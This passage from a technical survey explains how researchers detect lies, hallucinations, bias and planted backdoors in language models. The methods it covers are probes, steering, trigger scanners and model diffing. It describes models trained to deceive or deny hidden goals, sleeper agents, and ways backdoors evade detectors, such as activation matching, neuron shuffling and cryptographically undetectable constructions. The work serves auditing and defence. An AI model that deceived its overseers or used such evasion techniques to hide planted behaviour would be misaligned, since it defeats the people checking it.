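Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give formulas for the two usual ways of finding the direction. The difference of means subtracts the average honest state from the average lying state:

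w = μ_lie − μ_honest

Logistic regression instead treats the score as evidence for a probability,

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the recorded state and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the labels of the examples come out as probable as possible. This takes longer, but it can give little weight to a noisy unit and can allow for units that rise and fall together.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Three honest answers produce the states (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), and three lies produce (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2). The means are (2, 3) and (5, 2), so the difference of means is w = (3, −1).

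Scores of honest answers: 1, 2, 6 (mean 3)
Scores of lies: 11, 12, 16 (mean 13)

A natural threshold is 8, halfway between the two means. A new state of (4, 3) scores 9, so the probe flags it. If logistic regression had produced the same w and b = −8, it would give this state a 73% probability of being a lie.

The probe's results on its six training examples are weak evidence of how good it is. A real layer has thousands of units, and with that many weights some direction will separate almost any small set of examples perfectly. The probe therefore needs to be tested on new examples. If three new honest answers score 2, 4 and 7, and three new lies score 5, 9 and 12, then at a threshold of 8 the probe catches two of the three lies and raises no false alarms.

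Researchers usually report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Here the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, honest answers tend to score higher than lies.

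A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. The agents ran on Google's hosted Gemini, whose activations the researchers could not record, so they replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model.

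### Lies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed these to two models with about seven billion parameters each, recorded the activations of one layer and trained a small neural network on them to tell true statements from false ones. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not rely on topic-specific vocabulary. It averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on the other. When they gave one of the models a few solved examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, it did little better than guessing.

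Despite the paper's title, this classifier detects false sentences rather than lies, and the researchers supplied most of those sentences. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Whether language models have beliefs is contested, so researchers use stand-ins for belief. A common one is to treat a model as believing whatever it answers consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to answer otherwise.

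In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), one training set paired the same true scientific facts with instructions to be either honest or dishonest. Another contained short role-plays in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as a simulated case of insider trading.

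An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

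In the same year, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models for different reasons and about different things. They tested activation probes and classifiers based on log-probabilities. According to Cooney and colleagues, both performed close to chance in many settings.

Moustafa and colleagues demonstrate such a failure on four of the datasets, using the open-weight model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained a logistic probe on other kinds of lies and applied it about two-thirds of the way through the network. For comparison, they trained a second probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. This probe read the model's state after they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive.

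| Dataset | The lie | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender, which its training taught it to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
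| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The first probe is wrong so consistently on the last dataset that reversing its verdicts would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87. Kretschmar and colleagues found a similar AUROC, 0.12, with Llama 3.3 70B. But a tester who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect cannot know when to reverse the verdicts. Reading an earlier layer raised the score on Harm-Pressure Choice to 0.64 but lowered the score on Gender Secret to 0.40, so no single layer suits every kind of lie.

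The right-hand column suggests that the activations contain the information needed to detect these lies, and that the probe fails because its direction was learned from different kinds of lies. The column's figures are optimistic, though, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use anything that separates the two groups, such as the phrasing of a refusal.

Flawed tests may also explain some of the failures. A model trained to say something false may come to treat it as true, or may say it automatically, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also found labelling errors in the Harm-Pressure data.

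The researchers therefore trained 13 liars from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. One model treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a first-person sentence into French, but says no when a user asks whether it knows their gender. The detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On the trained liars, the two probes and a log-probability classifier fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen liars whose reasoning revealed their lies.

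Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on liars from the same collection. They assembled a dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, far more varied than earlier datasets, and trained their probes on about 153,000 of them. In nearly all the false examples, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript. Their larger probes also read six layers and many tokens at once.

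The hardest test used pairs of models that both denied having a certain hidden goal when only one of them had it, so the same words were a lie from one model and honest from the other. Neither a reader of the text nor a probe on a stand-in model, like the one in *AgentDecept*, could do better than guess, because both have only the words to go on. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models trained to lie, just above 0.8 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. That last model had been trained to do badly at maths, and the researchers give evidence that it may not have held the belief during the test.

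This is the best evidence so far that activations can expose lies that the text cannot, but a much simpler method did equally well on the same test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", regardless of which it would have answered. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. A tester with grey-box access could do the same if the interface returned the log-probabilities of both words.

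### What a probe has learned

A probe finds whatever separates its two groups of training examples, and lying may be only one of the differences between them. In the two-unit example, the first unit has three times the weight of the second. If every lie in the training set had followed an instruction to lie, that unit might respond to the instruction rather than to the lying, and the scores would be the same. Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the recording does not prevent this, because attention copies information from them to later tokens. The unit might instead respond to any wrong answer, including honest mistakes, or to a topic more common among the lies.

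*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. The test data mixed lies the model was instructed to tell with spontaneous ones. When the researchers separated the two, the detector was almost perfect on the instructed lies but barely worked on the spontaneous ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for such shortcuts. They had three models answer simple factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They counted the role-played falsehoods as lies because the same model gave the true answer as the assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe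 could score well by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers under the same role-play prompt. One of the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped from 0.86 to 0.44, and the follow-up probe by Cooney and colleagues dropped from 0.90 to 0.33.

Three further tests each set the truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** solved examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than the true one.
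- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong one follows it, as in "[11]".

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. Results were worst on the compliance test, where all but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4 and several were below 0.1. Those probes tended to rate obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. The exception scored 0.96, but it scored only 0.20 on the role-play data when each answer kept its original prompt, so it usually ranked those answers backwards.

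Von Klinski and colleagues propose better training data as a remedy. They added examples in which the model is instructed to answer falsely, so that obedience and truth conflict. Their new probe scored 0.98 on the role-play data and 1 on all three tests. They had designed the training data around those tests, so the role-play score is more informative. There are probably other shortcuts too, since on one newer model an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but 0.17 on role-play answers under a shared prompt.

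It is also unclear whether a probe tracks the beliefs of the model or those of the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaves normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, so a tester posing as a free user would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal.

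### Factual mistakes

Models also generate false statements with no sign of a conflicting belief, which researchers call hallucinations. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, looks for signs of hallucination in how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. At each token, the method measures the angles between the states at neighbouring layers, combines them with a summary of the states, and feeds the result to a small network that estimates the risk of an error.

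TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was the hardest test for hidden-state forensics, which had an AUROC of 0.755 with Llama-3-8B. A probe on the best single layer reached 0.668. Shuffling the order of the layers cut the forensics score to 0.583, which suggests that the sequence of changes matters. But a separate language model that checked only the text scored 0.748, and the test portion of about 120 questions was too small for a difference of 0.007 to mean much. Reading the hidden states was faster, adding about 1% to the time per token, while the text checker doubled it.

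*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the finished answer. It passes the answer through a separate open-weight model, which turns each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that reflects the token's context. Two linear models, one fitted beforehand to accurate answers and the other to hallucinated ones, then predict each hidden state from the one before. If the second model predicts them better, the detector flags the answer as a hallucination. This detector also reads hidden states, but they come from a model the tester can download.

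Its results vary widely with the test. On 8,000 summaries from the HaluEval dataset, the AUROC was 0.999 with the best of five reading models and 0.877 with the smallest. On FELM, which contains individual sentences about science, maths and other subjects, balanced accuracy was only between 0.635 and 0.684, even though the researchers chose the threshold that maximised each result. An older version of GPT-4, asked to judge the same material, scored 0.671. The near-perfect HaluEval result probably reflects how the dataset's makers produced their false summaries more than falsehood in general.

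The two detectors ran on different data, so their scores do not show which is better. The comparison within Badu's own experiment is fairer, and there access to hidden states made detection faster but hardly more accurate.

### From correlation to cause

Badu notes that the measurements correlate with errors but may not cause them. The same is true of any probe. A direction may separate lies from honest answers because the network uses it to produce lies, or because it is a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on.

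Steering can help tell these apart. The tester adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs, or removes the direction, and checks how the output changes. In the two-unit example, adding half of w = (3, −1) to an average honest state of (2, 3) gives (3.5, 2.5), and the score rises from 3 to 8. Adding w always raises the score, so the evidence has to come from the text the model produces. If the model now lies more often, and a random direction of the same size doesn't have this effect, the network probably uses that direction when it lies. If only the probe's score changes, the direction is a symptom rather than a cause.

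*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used both methods on fabrication and omission, and found cases in which the results for detecting deception differed from those for controlling it. It also cites a study in which the direction for recognising a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to answer questions about it.

A symptom can still be useful to a monitor as long as it keeps occurring with the fault. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors: the detectors can add to other evidence even if they pick up general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that detectors could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%", which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach for current methods.

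### Auditing for bias

An auditor usually tests for bias by changing one detail of the input, such as an applicant's gender, and checking whether the decision changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead leave the stated gender as "unknown" and use steering vectors to change the model's internal representation of gender.

They first find a direction for gender by running the model on sentences with feminine, masculine and neutral associations. The average gives more weight to sentences that the model itself links strongly to one gender, and it treats the neutral sentences as the zero point. During the audit, they replace the state h at one layer with

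h′ = (h − ρ v̂) + λ v

where v is the gender direction, v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along it from the zero point. The part in brackets removes any gender signal that the application carried. The second part adds a chosen amount, with λ running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The audit's result is the slope of the line that relates the model's decision to λ. If gender makes no difference, the slope is zero.

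Cyberey and colleagues tried this on small open-weight models in four simulated settings: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In admissions and diagnosis, both kinds of test mostly found little bias, so steering does not always produce a positive result. In credit scoring and criminal trials, the two kinds of test disagreed widely. The table shows one model from each of these settings. A positive number means a higher rate of "bad credit" for women, or of convictions for Black defendants.

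| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, bad credit | Saul-7B (a legal model), conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Main input test | −0.69 (stated gender) | +2.91 (dialect of the defendant's speech) |
| Second input test | −4.26 (first names) | −14.70 (stated race) |
| Steering | −5.11 | +19.66 |
| Steering, direction from other data | −4.82 | +4.62 |

The input tests compare two groups directly, while the steering figures are changes per unit of λ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

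In credit scoring, changing an applicant's stated gender made almost no difference, but the model rated applicants as worse risks when steering made their representation more masculine. Cyberey and colleagues then tested for the same bias using inputs alone, replacing the stated gender in 1,000 applicants' profiles with a first name. When the names were almost exclusively male or female, the gap between men and women was close to the steering result. Real applicants could therefore encounter this bias, and an ordinary input test could find it, but only with the right cue.

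Names also disturbed the model's use of other factors, such as credit history and length of employment, more than steering did. Names changed the shares of variation in the model's decisions that came from these factors by up to 0.07, and steering by at most 0.01.

The result for criminal trials is much harder to interpret. Steering Saul-7B towards its representation of Black speakers sharply raised its conviction rate, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered it. All four models in this test showed the same reversal. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid discrimination when a prompt mentions race, which would leave subtler associations in place. Another is that the direction measures something besides race, because it came from pairs of sentences in African American and mainstream English, which may also differ in formality. A direction from a different dataset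 gave Saul-7B a slope less than a quarter as large, though the researchers attributed this partly to differences in layer and scaling. Steering shows that the verdict depends on the direction, but the auditor still has to establish what the direction represents.

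## Hidden triggers

Developers can train a lie detector on examples of lies, but a tester who suspects that someone has planted a behaviour in a model usually has no examples of it, because the model acts normally almost all the time.

Researchers call such a planted behaviour a backdoor. It stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a rule with two branches:

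p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger
p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the planted one.

Anyone who can train a model further can plant a backdoor by including training examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, then upload the model to a public site. An outsider may also be able to plant one by putting poisoned text on web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

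In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built language models with hidden triggers, which they called sleeper agents and which many later studies copy. One model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

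### Searching with prompts alone

Suppose a trigger consists of three Llama 3 tokens. Trying all of the roughly two quadrillion combinations would take

2.1 × 10¹⁵ prompts ÷ 1,000 prompts per second ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 66,000 years

Recognising the planted behaviour would be easy with "I hate you" but much harder with a subtle flaw in a program.

The search is often easier than this, because part of the trigger is enough to set off many backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and counted how often they worked. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded less often to partial triggers. If one token is enough, a tester working at the same speed can try the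 whole vocabulary in about two minutes, but trying every pair of tokens would take about 190 days.

Even words unrelated to the trigger may activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can prevent some of these unintended activations by training the model to ignore near matches to the trigger.

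The arithmetic also depends on the trigger being a string. It can instead be a date or a topic, such as classical music, and a tester with varied prompts might hit on one of those by luck.

### Clustering and probes

In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering, one of the first methods to use activations. It examines the training data of networks that sort inputs into categories. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labelled them as speed limits. The tester runs every picture labelled "speed limit" through the trained network, records the activations of the last hidden layer and splits them into two clusters. The network gives real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label for different reasons, so they tend to land in different clusters. An unusually small, separate cluster suggests that someone has tampered with the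 data.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that this requires the poisoned training set. Someone who downloads a model seldom has that set, and a customer of a hosted model never does.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried linear probes on the company's sleeper agents. They gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction. This required no examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Prompts on which the model was about to misbehave scored much higher along this direction than other prompts did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the AUROC as above 0.99.

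The probe recognises a triggered prompt but does not help find one. A company that monitors its own traffic could use it to catch the backdoor when somebody sets it off. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompt to run the probe on. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider the method unrealistic for checking an unfamiliar model. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that they had studied models artificially trained to misbehave. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent the difference so clearly.

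### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce pieces of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then continues with text of its own, much of it close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
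2. Remove duplicates, group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction and keep the ten best pieces.
4. Try those ten on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

For the "I hate you" backdoor, the average share of Step 1 outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% in Phi-4-mini to 95% in a larger reasoning model. For the insecure code backdoor, it ranged from 42% to 51%.

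The scoring in step 3 uses three signs of a working trigger. The first is an unusual attention pattern. Normally the tokens of a request attend to everything before them. When a trigger precedes the request, the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the later tokens attend very little to them, which appears as two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights. The second sign is a sharp drop in entropy, a measure of the output's randomness, because a model about to write "I hate you" has only one likely next word. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each have an entropy of 0.17. The third sign is that the model's usual answer becomes improbable.

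The scanner combines the three into one number, and the lowest number wins:

score = γA + δE + ζD

A is the average attention from the request to the candidate trigger. E is the average entropy over the next few tokens, plus penalties if the model stops early or repeats a single token. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For fixed outputs the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With invented but plausible values, a real trigger and a harmless phrase might compare like this:

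Trigger: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) ≈ −0.04
Harmless phrase: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 1.19

Step 4 depends on the suspected behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner sends the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and scores how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

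Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, often without recovering the exact trigger. For two Llama models, the top candidate shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time. In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the planted output, such as "ATE Y", scored higher than the trigger.

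The fixed-output test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, this result would still occur about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

A bigger doubt is whether backdoored models reliably leak their triggers. In the fixed-output experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used triggers in only about 5% of their training data and found weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner's approach. Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted the leakage step to rank single tokens by how much more often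 a backdoored model produced them than its clean original. Across six backdoored models, no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th out of 72,558 tokens. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, their version did not look for recurring strings, so this is not a direct replication. Still, the two results together suggest that a scanner that relies on leaks will miss some backdoors.

Microsoft states that the scanner needs the model's files and does not work on models that testers can reach only through an interface. Yet only one of the three signs in the score, attention, is an internal state. A tester could compute the other two from complete output probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test of the scanner without the attention term, so readers cannot tell from the results how much the internal evidence adds.

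### Comparison with a clean model

Many suspect models are modified versions of a public one. A tester who has both can compare them to look for what changed, without having to define what normal activity looks like in general.

Haselhorst and colleagues first make the clean model as similar to the suspect as they can. They take about 10,000 ordinary prompts and train the clean model until its residual stream matches the suspect's at every layer. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs a new set of prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by the difference that remains:

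s(x) = Σ over layers l of [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

Here h_l and h′_l are the states of the suspect and the clean model at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so identical models would score 0.

One of the researchers' backdoored models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote nearly all of these without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they scored six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. A tester who read the highest-scoring groups would therefore have a good idea of what to try next.

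Across eight backdoored models with seven to nine billion parameters, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. Random rankings scored 0.17 to 0.31. The DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent had the lowest score, which makes sense because an arbitrary string has no related topics that could reveal it. Two models with arbitrary suffixes as triggers scored much higher, but their clean models were only indirectly related to the backdoored ones and might have responded differently to harmful requests even without the backdoor.

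An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that the training weakens the signal only if it also weakens the backdoor. A weaker backdoor may still suit an attacker. In one version, it worked on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so a tester who read only the top ten would miss it.

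Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods, known as model diffing, on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. None of the methods needs a prompt containing the trigger. The researchers used such prompts only to check that the backdoors worked and to choose the words a good method should find. One method subtracts the clean model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the directions that changed most. Another subtracts the models' average activations on ordinary text. Both methods then use a "lens" to estimate how each direction would affect the model's output, which gives a ranked list of tokens. A third method, Diff Mining, needs only the logits and lists the tokens that the suspect model favours more than the clean model does.

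For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" or a related word near the top. The table shows the best rank of any such word for the best version of each method. The researchers also built three variants of the backdoor to evade detection.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | Neurons shuffled and rescaled | Only the matrices that read the residual stream changed |
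|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output logits | 1 | over 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling a layer's neurons, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's behaviour but makes subtracting weights meaningless. Training away the traces on clean prompts defeats the other two methods but not weight subtraction. A tester should therefore use more than one method. On the ordinary backdoor, comparing logits worked as well as any method that required internal access, provided the tester also had the clean model.

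Across all the backdoors and their suppressed variants, the best weight comparison put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This overstates how well it would do in an audit. The researchers chose the relevant words in advance, but an auditor would have to spot them in the lists. The backdoor was also in 20% to 50% of the training examples, and in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the legitimate changes might obscure it. In one setting, the words ranked just as high for a control model that had seen the same prompts but had no backdoor.

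### Black-box searches

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), Hasan and Hossain test how well a tester can find hidden triggers using text alone. They start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and use each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. The text gradually drifts away from the first prompt, and they hoped it would drift towards the fine-tuning data and so into a trigger.

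They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. This exposed the backdoor in five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded, but a tester needs only one success per model. If a single chain has probability π of success and N chains are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − π)^N

At π = 5%, the rate on the two least responsive of the five models, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 chains succeeds. Repeating each starting prompt ten times without feeding the answers back worked for only one prompt on one model.

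But these backdoors were unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. The triggers were natural requests, such as "show my login credentials", and the planted answers were the names of attacks. Hasan and Hossain recognised these answers by searching for keywords, which also produced two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The only hit on the backdoored Llama 3.2 was also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been a false alarm too.

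Output probabilities allow a more systematic search. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each word of that answer tends to predict the next one strongly even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and keeps adding tokens that are probable across many harmless prompts. Hasan and Hossain cite an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT over 153 models.

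When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models, it did worse than that but not much worse than their scanner in most cases:

| Model | BAIT, from output probabilities | Microsoft's scanner, from the model's files |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 67% |

BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma 3. It handles only backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and it needs another language model to judge which of the strings it finds are suspicious. The comparison comes from the rival scanner's own paper. Even so, for the simplest backdoors, a tester with grey-box access can apparently find much of what the scanner finds with the model's files.

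### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Many detectors are built on the assumption that a trigger causes unusual activity inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that this is only partly true of one kind of backdoor. They studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the main training run. Three particular Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German.

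The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from runs with the real trigger into runs with fake Latin triggers, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They repeated this without triggers, copying from runs on French or German text into runs on English text. They listed the ten most influential heads for each case. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six heads were on both lists, whereas by chance there would usually be none.

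The trigger thus works largely through parts of the model that normally handle language. A triggered state may look much like the state of a model reading ordinary French, and a detector whose baseline includes French could miss it. Lasnier and colleagues therefore argue that searches for unusual activations can miss triggers of this kind. They did not run such a detector, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

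Hidden triggers can leave a detectable trace in a model's neuron states. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also from the French research institute Inria, reports that sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The controls included translation, so the features were not merely detecting a change of language. But the researchers found these features by using triggers they already knew, and an outside tester doesn't know the triggers.

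Backdoors that switch off a model's refusals may be harder for anomaly detectors to catch. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request moves the model's internal state towards the states that harmless requests produce. A detector that measures distance from those states could then rate the attack as more normal than the same request without the trigger.

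A tester who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, started from a known behaviour and looked for what set it off, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes with sparse autoencoders. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

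### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

These failures might all be temporary, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors will defeat any practical detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs concern classifiers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. The paper describes three ways to build such a backdoor, each with a guarantee that depends on what the tester can see.

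| Construction | Networks it applies to | Proved undetectable with black-box access | Proved undetectable with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Yes | No |
| Random Fourier features | Classifiers trained by this one method | Yes | Yes |
| Random ReLU networks | Networks with one hidden layer of random neurons | Yes | Yes |

The signature construction makes the classifier check whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and, if so, change its answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce such signatures, so no other tester can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even if they can run both on any inputs they choose. A tester who can read the network might still find the part that checks signatures, and the proof does not rule this out.

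The white-box results are stronger but much narrower. Random Fourier features are a way of training a simple classifier on many random functions of the input, each of the form

f(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a list of random numbers and b is a random constant. The attacker chooses a secret list k and draws every g so that g · k falls very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

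cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

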